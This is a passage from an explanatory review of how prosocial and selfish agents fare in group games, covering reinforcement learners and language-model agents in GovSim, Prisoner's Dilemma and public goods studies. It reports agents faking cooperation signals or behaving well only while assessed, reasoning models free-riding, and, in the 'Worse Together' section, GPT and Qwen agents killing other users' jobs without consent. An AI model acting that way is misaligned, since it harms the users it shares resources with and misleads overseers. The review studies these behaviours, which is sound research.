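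change in overall prosocial share = Cov(w, q) + average of (w × change in q inside the group)

Here w is a group's average reward divided by the population's average. The covariance measures selection between groups, and is positive if groups with more prosocial agents earn more. The other term measures selection inside groups, which favours selfish agents in this game. With four groups whose average rewards are 2.0, 1.8, 1.2 and 1.0, the population average is 1.5, so w is 1.33, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.67.

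| Prosocial agents in each group | 4 and 1 | 5, 4, 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Assortment (r) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Mean reward, prosocial / selfish | 1.36 / 1.64 | 1.68 / 1.32 |
| Change from selection between groups | +6.0 points | +11.3 points |
| Change from selection inside groups | −10.7 points | −5.3 points |
| Prosocial share afterwards | 45.3% | 56.0% |

Adding the two uniform groups helps because it widens the differences between groups, and because selfish agents can't gain on prosocial ones in a group with only one type. In this game, the prosocial share rises if more than half of the variation in type is between groups. With random groups of five, a fifth of the variation is between groups, and with r = 0.375, exactly half is. *Price's equation made clear* explains that the equation now underlies theories of both kin selection and group selection, which began as competing explanations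 for altruism.

The gain lasts only if the population keeps sorting itself. If the next generation, which is 56% prosocial, formed groups at random, the prosocial share would drop to 47% in one step.

### Evolving preferences in Cleanup and Harvest

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) ran the main test of these ideas with deep reinforcement learners in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. They trained a population of 50 agents on five-player Cleanup and Harvest, drawing new groups for every episode. Each agent had a policy network that chose its actions and a small reward network that added a social term to its training reward. The reward network received a smoothed record of every player's recent rewards, so the social term could come to favor altruism, envy or neither.

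The agents learned their policies during training, while the weights of the reward networks evolved more slowly. From time to time, slightly altered copies of more successful networks replaced less successful ones. An agent's success was its own return, meaning the apples it collected minus losses from the fining beam.

The researchers compared several ways of forming groups and assigning reward networks.

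| Groups | Reward network | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | about 0 | about 400 |
| Random | one per agent | no better | moderately better |
| Sorted by cooperativeness | none | no better | no better |
| Sorted by cooperativeness | one per agent | very high | very high |
| Random | one shared by the group | very high | very high |

Under random matching, evolving a separate preference for each agent did not improve results in Cleanup. An agent whose reward network led it to clean would have helped its four partners but earned less than they did, so selection removed such networks, as Hamilton's rule predicts when relatedness is zero (r = 0).

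Wang and colleagues ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those with similar ranks. They measured this in Cleanup by the number of steps an agent had spent cleaning in its last episode, and in Harvest by how far the agent's return had fallen below the group's average. If such a ranking separated two types of agent perfectly, at most one of the ten groups in a population of 50 would contain both.

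Matching did not help agents without reward networks. Cleaning in one episode brought an agent better partners only in the next, and a learner that maximises its reward within an episode doesn't account for that later benefit. Evolution does, because it selects on average returns over many episodes. Matching therefore worked only when agents had preferences that evolution could select, and those preferences would not have survived without it.

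The method in the last row of the table did not use sorting. For each episode, the system drew one reward network from a separate population and gave it to all five players, who had different policies. It evaluated the reward network by the group's total return. These groups did as well as the sorted groups and the inequity-averse agents that Hughes and colleagues had designed by hand.

A shared network prevents a selfish mutant from arising among prosocial group members, because a mutation that makes the network selfish makes all five players selfish. In the five-player game, that group would earn 5 while a group with a prosocial network earned 10, so selection would remove the mutation. The within-group selection term is zero because every member has the same preference. Assortment between preferences is 1 by construction, even though the policies are matched at random.

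This makes the shared network a good way to find a preference, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether the preference would survive if a selfish learner with its own reward network joined a group that shared a prosocial one. A designer who evolved a preference this way would still need to run that test.

Free-riding could also re-emerge through the policies. These were still selected by individual return, so a policy that left the cleaning to others could spread. Perhaps for this reason, equality in Cleanup was unstable during training and lower than in Harvest, even when total returns were high.

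The evolved networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, it was enough for an agent to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the two weights in the final layer were large and had opposite signs, which suggests a more complicated preference. Networks that used the players' expected future rewards did worse than those that used past rewards, probably because agents first had to learn to predict future rewards accurately.

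### Letting agents choose their partners

Sorting by rank requires a central matchmaker, but agents can also create assortment by choosing their own partners. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) tested this with only selfish agents. In each round, every agent saw the others' last moves and chose a partner for a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the partner couldn't refuse.

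With random partners, the agents learned to defect and never stopped. With partner choice, they passed through four phases:

1. At first, agents chose partners badly and nearly all of them learned to defect.
2. From about episode 2,500, they could find partners that had just cooperated, and mostly exploited them.
3. From about episode 5,000, more agents learned to defect against partners that had defected, and exploitation fell.
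4. After about episode 15,000, most agents played tit-for-tat and most games ended in mutual cooperation.

In the second phase, partner choice made cooperators easier to exploit, because defectors also chose cooperative partners. The later recovery of cooperation depended on agents that retaliated, which altruists with a fixed weight on others' rewards don't do. Being able to refuse a partner would protect these altruists more directly.

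An agent that defected against a defector looked like a defector in the next round, so fewer agents chose to play with it. Unconditional cooperators avoided this problem and earned the most in the third phase. That result is less encouraging because an exploited cooperator got 0, the same as for not playing. Being chosen more often could therefore raise its total but never lower it. In the five-player game, by contrast, a contributor among four free-riders earns 0.4 when it could have earned 1.0.

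Unlike the learners that Wang and colleagues sorted, these agents made many choices within one episode, so they could learn that cooperating now brings better partners later. More exploration sped up the phases but left less cooperation at the end. With too little exploration, agents failed to reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes.

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, found less benefit from partner choice. Their populations had five selfish learners, each of which chose a partner for ten rounds based on a running score. Cooperating raised the score by 1 and defecting lowered it by 1. Agents could also punish, which raised the score by 2 if the target had defected and lowered it by 3 if the target had cooperated.

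When punishing a defector gave the punisher a net loss of 3 units of reward, no population reached cooperation. A good score could attract better partners, but this wasn't enough to make agents punish. When the environment gave punishers enough reward for a net gain of 2, all populations learned to cooperate. Partner choice then increased cooperation further among agents that punished their own partners, and removed the cycles in which free-riding rose and fell. It slightly delayed cooperation when outsiders did the punishing.

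The two studies differ in population size, memory and length of training, so they don't show exactly when partner choice is enough. All the agents in both were selfish, so the studies test whether partner choice can teach selfish learners to cooperate, not how well it protects agents that are prosocial from the start. In Tennant and colleagues' mixed populations, some of the moral agents learned to choose defectors as partners.

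Wang and Wu's theoretical study *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023, revised August 2026) explains why some prosocial agents choose badly. It assumes that agents keep changing partners until no two of them would both strictly gain by pairing up. Suppose two agents can each pull a lever or wait at a door. If one pulls and the other waits, the one that pulls gets 2 and the one that waits gets 8. If both wait, they get 3 each, and if both pull, they get nothing.

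A team-reward agent will pull the lever for a selfish partner, earning 2 while the partner earns 8, because the total is then 10. If it took turns with another team-reward agent instead, each would average 5, but the total would still be 10, so it has no reason to move and may stay with the selfish partner. An altruist with λ = 0.5 would leave, because it values taking turns at 7.5 and staying at 6. However, Wang and Wu show that every fixed weighting of selfishness and efficiency does worse than some competitor in some game.

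Wang and Wu identify two kinds of preference that avoid this problem when agents can see each other's types. An agent with the first kind gives priority to an efficient total payoff, then maximises its own. An agent with the second, which they call parochial, values only interactions with its own type and maximises the total payoff within them. If types are hidden, only the parochial preference keeps its advantage. An agent with the other preference can't be sure who will accept its offer to pair up, so it may stay in a bad match. A parochial agent gets no value from that match, so it loses nothing by leaving. The analysis describes where matching would settle but doesn't show that learning agents would get there.

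### Signals that agents can fake

All sorting needs information about who is prosocial, but it can be imperfect. Suppose half the population is selfish, and a matchmaker labels each agent correctly with probability a, then groups agents with the same label. The assortment is (2a − 1)², which exceeds the 0.375 needed in the five-player game if a is above 81%. The matchmaker can therefore mislabel almost one agent in five.

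That calculation assumes that errors are random. A selfish agent that can get the prosocial label at no loss to itself joins the same groups as the contributors and earns 0.6 more than they do on average, so it will spread no matter how accurate the labels are for everyone else. Biologists call a visible mark that lets altruists recognise each other a green beard. Wang and colleagues describe their ranking as a green-beard strategy based on an honest signal, and they left deception to future work.

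Their measures look easy to fool. An agent in Cleanup could raise its rank by using its cleaning action where there is no waste. In Harvest, an agent that is bad at finding apples would rank as cooperative.

A signal is harder to fake if sending it means cooperating. But Dasgupta and Musolesi point out that an agent judged only by its last move could cooperate now and then to attract a partner and exploit it. Suppose a matchmaker groups agents in the five-player game by whether they contributed in the last round. A selfish agent that alternates earns 2.6 when it keeps its unit among contributors, then 0.4 when it contributes in a group of selfish agents to restore its record. Its average of 1.5 is less than the 2.0 that steady contributors earn. But if three of its four partners in that group are also contributing to restore their records, it earns 1.6 there and 2.1 on average. A group of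 alternating agents could therefore earn more than steady contributors, and the matchmaker would need a longer record of each agent's moves.

A matchmaker could try to infer each agent's altruism weight from its behaviour instead of counting cooperative moves. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) studies agents that maximise their own reward plus this weight times the average reward of the others. An observer sees only the agents' actions, so it may be unclear whether an agent that keeps bringing another ingredients in a kitchen cares about the other agent or simply likes carrying ingredients.

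An observer can separate these explanations by watching the same agent in different groups, because the agent's own tastes stay the same while the partners it might be helping change. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that the observer can recover the altruism weight exactly by seeing each agent in two groups that differ enough. The proof assumes that agents play a particular kind of equilibrium in which better actions are more likely. Their best practical method drops that assumption and requires only near-optimal behaviour.

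The method was tested on random three-player games and a cooking game in which two of three chefs work at a time. On the error scale used below, 1 means no better than guessing.

| Data | Random games | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|
| Several groups | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| One group | 0.352 | 0.076 |

Both rows used the same number of demonstrations, so the improvement came from seeing agents with different partners. A matchmaker that regularly moves agents between groups would collect such data anyway. It would need a lot of data, though, since the random games used 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each.

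The method also assumes that an agent's altruism doesn't depend on its partner and that agents know what the others find rewarding. An agent that cooperates only with cooperators breaks the first assumption, as does a selfish agent that behaves well while being assessed. Even without deception, behaviour in some games reveals very little. In the five-player game, for example, no observer could tell an altruist with λ = 0.4 from one with λ = 1. That wouldn't matter for matching in this game, but it would if the matchmaker used the estimate in a game that requires more altruism.

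### Assortment without a signal, and how mixing erodes it

Agents can also be grouped with their own kind because they share an origin. Suppose each of the five members of a group is a copy of one of F agents drawn at random from a large population. The probability that two members are copies of the same original is then 1/F, and this is also the assortment, r. With two originals r is 0.5, which is high enough in the five-player game, but with three it is 0.33, which is too low. A company that fills each team with copies of a single agent gets r = 1 without inspecting any agent's preferences.

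Alger and Weibull describe a looser version, in which a new preference appears in one group and spreads to some of its members. In their example, 40 of 100 students adopt new business ethics from a teacher, and half of all partnerships form between classmates. The assortment is about 0.2 (39/99 × 0.5). It would be the same if a developer retrained 40 agents in a batch of 100 and half of each agent's partners came from its own batch. To reach an assortment of 0.375, the developer would have to retrain about 75 of the 100.

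Mixing reduces this kind of assortment quickly. If every group starts uniform and randomly drawn outsiders then take a share x of all places, r falls to (1 − x)², because two members are reliably of the same type only if neither is an outsider. Cooperation in the five-player game can survive with outsiders in up to 39% of places. Some forms of cooperation withstand much less mixing. *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* finds that cooperators that destroy themselves for their group persist only if groups start with no more than about 1.5 members on average, so that most groups are uniform.

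Prosocial agents need less assortment if they stop contributing when too few others in their group contribute. *Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow* models a repeated public goods game with agents that contribute in the first round and then continue only if enough others did. The more rounds they play, the more migration between groups they can withstand.

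The five-player game gives a similar result. Suppose a few agents of this kind, which continue only if everybody contributed, enter a selfish population. With probability r all their partners are of their own type, and otherwise all are selfish. They do better than the selfish agents if

r > 0.6 / (T + 0.6)

where T is the number of rounds. One round gives the usual 0.375, but ten rounds give 0.057. A conditional agent in a bad group loses 0.6 once, while one in a good group gains 1.0 in every round. Combining a little assortment with agents that can stop is therefore far less demanding than relying on assortment to protect unconditional altruists.

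### The cost to excluded agents

Sorting benefits prosocial agents partly at the expense of those left out. The table compares random groups with perfectly sorted ones when half the population is selfish. It covers the original five-player game and the two variants, one in which each agent gets 2 if all five contribute and one in which each gets 2 if at least one does. The cells give the mean reward of prosocial agents, selfish agents and the whole population.

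| Game | Random groups | Sorted groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.20 / 1.80 / 1.50 | 2.00 / 1.00 / 1.50 |
| All five needed | 0.13 / 1.00 / 0.56 | 2.00 / 1.00 / 1.50 |
| One volunteer needed | 2.00 / 2.88 / 2.44 | 2.00 / 1.00 / 1.50 |

In the original game, sorting lowers each selfish agent's payoff by 0.8 and raises each prosocial agent's by the same amount, so the average doesn't change. The population gains only if selfish agents then become rarer or learn to contribute. When all five contributions are needed, sorting raises the average payoff immediately without lowering the selfish agents' payoffs. When one volunteer is enough, sorting lowers the selfish agents' payoffs without raising the prosocial agents', because the extra volunteers end up in groups that already have one.

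Cleanup is closer to the volunteer game, since a few cleaners can serve a whole group. Sorting agents in Cleanup for a single deployment may lower the total by leaving the selfish groups with a dirty river. Sorting makes more sense if it also determines which agents the designer copies, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

Matching mistakes hurt prosocial agents most. A contributor wrongly placed with four selfish agents earns 0.4 per round, compared with an average of 1.2 in random groups and 2.0 with other contributors. If the matchmaker judges agents by their returns, as in Harvest, it could repeatedly misplace a prosocial agent that is unusually good at finding apples. Parochial agents create a similar problem for newcomers, because they refuse prosocial agents of any type other than their own. A trial period in which newcomers play with a few established contributors would limit both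 kinds of error, though each selfish newcomer would exploit those contributors until the trial ended.

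## Language-model agents that cooperate and free-ride in one group

The learners described so far start untrained, so their training reward shapes nearly everything they do. An agent built on a language model already has habits from its training on text and human feedback, and its operator can change its goal by rewriting its prompt, the instructions it is given. It may free-ride because its operator prompted it to look after itself, because it is selfish by default, or because further training on its own reward taught it to.

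Only an agent of the last kind is a selfish learner in the strict sense. Almost all the experiments below use prompted models whose weights (learned parameters) stay fixed. Only the fine-tuning experiments at the end train the model. Like the frozen agents in the Melting Pot tests, a prompted agent can still react to what it sees, which here includes the earlier rounds of a game.

### A greedy newcomer in GovSim

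In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see everyone's catch and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100, so each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

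The prompts encouraged neither greed nor cooperation. GPT-4o did best of the 15 models, but it kept the resource going for all 12 months in only 53% of its runs, and many of the other models lost it within two months. These failures don't show that any agent was free-riding. The resource lasted significantly longer when the prompt explained what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount, so some agents had probably just failed to foresee the damage.

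In a separate test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a sustainable catch before a selfish fifth agent joined, with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare.

| | Five ordinary agents | With the newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that lasted 12 months | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Mean survival (months) | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Mean gain per agent (maximum 120) | 66.0 | 34.8 |
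| Equality (maximum 100) | 94.4 | 71.7 |

The drop in the first row is a difference of three runs out of 15 (five in each of three scenarios), which could easily be chance. The drop in gain is more convincing because it is about twice the baseline's margin of error. But the averages include the newcomer, so they don't show how much the original four lost to exploitation. The equality score doesn't show who came out ahead either, and the newcomer had missed three months of harvests.

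In one run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month and then cut back after talking with the others. A selfish learner would have no reason to respond to an argument unless ignoring it had previously lowered its reward. The prompted newcomer may therefore be easier to restrain than a trained one.

The newcomer test used only GPT-4o. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the main GovSim experiments and tried other languages. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse* (2026) uses GovSim to study self-governance. No one seems to have tested a greedy newcomer among current models yet.

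### Aggressive strategies in a repeated dilemma

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. GPT-4o then turned each strategy into a program that played matches of 1,000 rounds. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models. The table gives mean payoffs per round under the basic prompt.

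| Model | Cooperative with cooperative | Cooperative against aggressive | Aggressive against cooperative | Aggressive with aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.99 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.98 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.00 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.00 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 1.99 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3.00 | 1.07 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

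These results bear on exploitation because they include both sides' payoffs. Only GPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned clearly more than their cooperative partners, and even they would have earned more by cooperating. The 2025 study found that the cooperative strategies mostly started by cooperating and then roughly copied their partner's last move, so a selfish learner facing such a partner should learn to cooperate. Telling an agent to be aggressive is therefore different from telling it to earn as much as possible.

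The payoffs also imply that, in a large population containing only GPT-4o's aggressive and cooperative strategies, the aggressive ones would earn more once they made up over 78% of it. This invasion threshold is 91% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The four newer models have no threshold under this prompt because their cooperative strategies earn more at any share, though Gemini 2.5 Flash's do so only by a tiny margin when most of the population is aggressive.

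Both studies then let successful strategies spread through populations of 12 until only one type was left. When the three types started out equally common, the aggressive type won between 2% and 27% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Zúñiga Bolívar found that the cooperative type won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral type in the other two.

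Cooperation was much less secure when eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and each move had a 10% chance of flipping. The aggressive type then won 52% to 77% of runs with the newer models, compared with 67% expected by chance, so these models did not reliably protect cooperators. Random errors make it harder to tell an exploiter from a cooperator whose move was flipped.

### Selfish agents in larger groups

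In a public goods game, an agent that stops contributing to punish a free-rider hurts everyone else too, whereas in a two-player game it hurts only the other player. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the language-model experiment closest to the step-by-step sweep of group mixes that a designer needs. For each of three games, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies for the group's benefit and 512 for the agent's own. Groups of 4, 16, 64 or 256 strategies then played 20 rounds, with every possible mix of the two kinds. Each strategy received only the number of others that had cooperated in the previous round.

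In the public goods game, contributions were doubled and split equally among the group, so a group of five would play exactly the five-player game. With Claude and GPT, total welfare fell sharply when the share of collective strategies dropped to about 40%. Welfare fell less with Gemini because its selfish strategies contributed more often. These scores cover the whole group, so they show when cooperation fails but not how much the collective agents lose before then.

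In four-player tests, Claude's and GPT's collective strategies were fairly close to a lenient rule of contributing if at least one partner did so in the previous round. Gemini's were closest to a strict rule of contributing only if all partners had. Suppose every prosocial agent in the five-player game contributes in the first round and then follows one of these rules, while selfish agents never contribute. Each cell gives a prosocial agent's reward over 20 rounds, then a selfish agent's.

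| Selfish agents | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 / – | 40 / – |
| 1 | 32 / 52 | 20.6 / 21.6 |
| 2 | 24 / 44 | 20.2 / 21.2 |
| 3 | 16 / 36 | 19.8 / 20.8 |
| 4 | 19.4 / 20.4 | 19.4 / 20.4 |

Under the lenient rule, a lone selfish agent gets 52 by free-riding and would get 40 by contributing. Under the strict rule, it gets 21.6 by free-riding, so it has a good reason to contribute until the last round. The strict rule also limits a prosocial agent's shortfall to 0.6 over the whole game, although one free-rider is enough to end cooperation.

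If groups form at random and types with higher payoffs spread, agents with the lenient rule always lose to selfish ones. Agents with the strict rule do better than selfish ones as long as (1 − p)⁴ × 19 is greater than 0.6, where p is the share of selfish agents. This holds for p up to 58%. In groups of 64, the same calculation gives a limit of less than 5%, because a group with 63 other members nearly always includes a free-rider.

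Willis and colleagues found a similar effect of group size in simulations of 512 users over 2,000 generations, in which users copied the model and instruction of others with higher payoffs. The table gives the final share of collective agents, then welfare on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% / 65% | 11% / 4% |
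| Collective risk | 18% / 57% | 9% / 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% / 91% | 19% / 15% |

The paper attributes the better results in small groups to selection between groups, since a group of four sometimes contains only collective strategies by chance. But random grouping doesn't stop selfish strategies from outcompeting unconditional contributors in this public goods game, so the strategies' responses to each other probably mattered too. In the collective risk game, everyone gets a benefit if at least half the group contributes. The collective strategies contributed more than necessary, so selfish agents could free-ride without endangering the benefit.

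*Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) also mixes the two types. Its design puts three cooperators and three free-riders in one group for 20 rounds while each side's written rules evolve. Each unit contributed returns 0.25 to every agent. If only the cooperators contribute, they get back 0.75 for each unit they contribute, so they are worse off than if nobody contributed. To gain from contributing, they would have to change the free-riders' behaviour, for instance through the punishment the game allows.

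### Free-riding without instructions

Models may also free-ride when the prompt doesn't set a goal. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested this with groups of seven agents over 15 rounds. In every round, each agent received 20 tokens and joined one of two pools, only one of which allowed members to punish or reward each other. Contributions to each pool were increased by 60% and split equally among its members. The researchers counted an agent as free-riding if it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

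| Model | Mean contribution | Free-riding | In the pool without sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 72% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 52% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.4% |

The top three are reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Their last two columns nearly match, which suggests that the free-riders were mostly in one pool and the contributors in the other. If so, the free-riders got little or nothing from the contributors, and the experiment mainly shows agents failing to cooperate with others like themselves.

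Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation. Their data support this but don't show that reasoning causes free-riding in general, since o3-mini never free-rode at its medium setting. The newer models in Zúñiga Bolívar's study also cooperated in 88% to 100% of moves when two neutral strategies met. But they were playing a two-player game in which retaliation is easy, so the result doesn't show how they would behave by default in a group of seven.

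Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) studied defaults in populations of 12 agents over ten generations. The agents played a donor game, where one agent gives up some of its resources and its partner receives twice that amount. Agents never met the same partner twice, but they could see what their current partner had recently given to others. After each generation's 12 rounds, the richest half survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'.

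Every agent had instructions to maximise its own final resources, so the instructions can't explain why the models behaved differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents increased their donations and reached substantial cooperation in three of five runs. GPT-4o's results declined in all five, and Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement. Average donations began at 50% to 54% in the three successful Claude runs, and at 44% and 47% in the other two. Cooperation may depend on initial donations passing a threshold, though five runs are too few to be sure.

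Selection favoured increasingly generous agents in six generations of the best Claude run and two generations of the best GPT-4o run. So the Claude agents seem to have protected givers from less generous members of their own population. But each population used only one model, so the experiment didn't test who would gain if GPT-4o agents joined a cooperative Claude population. The three models are also from 2024, and no published study appears to have repeated the experiment with current ones.

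### One agent for each user

A group can also do badly when no agent is trying to take advantage of the others. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. They used 77 scenarios and up to five recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-max.

In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 agents, each working for a different researcher, shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a single agent achieved 64%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. This looks like free-riding, but an idle agent also leaves its own user's jobs undone.

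Some agents harmed other users directly. GPT and Qwen agents killed or scaled down other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 agents never did. A Claude model judged whether there was consent, and its judgments were not checked against human ones. This behaviour is closer to exploitation, since one user loses work so that another's can run. Yet runs with such interference usually achieved more total value than other runs of the same scenario, so the behaviour would look like an improvement if judged by group performance alone.

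In group orders and bookings, the main problem was probably that the agent placing the order hadn't read a message it needed, which more altruism wouldn't have fixed. In 94% to 99% of completed team runs, one user's special request was sent to that agent, but it was in the agent's input when it placed the order in only 47% to 67%. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, the request went through in 73% of cases, compared with 46% when they reran them without the check.

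### Fine-tuning on moral rewards

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can produce a selfish or prosocial agent without relying on a prompt. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained GPT-4o on examples of the choices that a self-interested agent or Alger and Weibull's homo moralis would make in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The self-interested version isn't a selfish learner, because it copies those choices instead of learning from its own rewards when selfishness benefits it.

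Reinforcement learning is closer to the earlier experiments. Developers have fine-tuned language models on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with explicit moral rewards, including versions of the utilitarian and deontological rewards that Tennant and colleagues gave to simpler learners. A model card on the hosting site FriendliAI describes one such recipe, in which the model's reward is its game payoff, minus a penalty of 0.75 if it defects after its partner has cooperated. The card compares two models trained this way, and the table shows how often each cooperated after each outcome.

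| Previous round | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 100% | 94% |
| Only the partner defected | 0% | 100% |
| Only the model defected | 100% | 100% |
| Both defected | 0% | 100% |

Gemma learned to reciprocate, so a defector can exploit it only once. Mistral learned to cooperate even with defectors, which would let a selfish partner exploit it in every round. The reward allows both behaviours because it penalises defection only against a cooperator. The training partner played tit-for-tat, so a model that cooperated reliably would rarely have seen a defection. A model card is weak evidence, but a designer can easily run the same check.

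*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) cites earlier findings that ethical constraints can encourage cooperation but may also make models easier for self-interested agents to exploit. These findings fit the Mistral result better than the Gemma one. *Pedagogical Games* reports that fine-tuning on numerical games with moral rewards reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated settings, but only when the training included repeated public goods games. This reduction doesn't imply more resistance to free-riders, since an agent that never retaliates could also take few harmful actions.

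Removing the penalty from the model card's recipe would make the model a selfish learner in the strict sense. No published experiment appears to have put such a model into a group of prosocial language-model agents and measured what each side earned.
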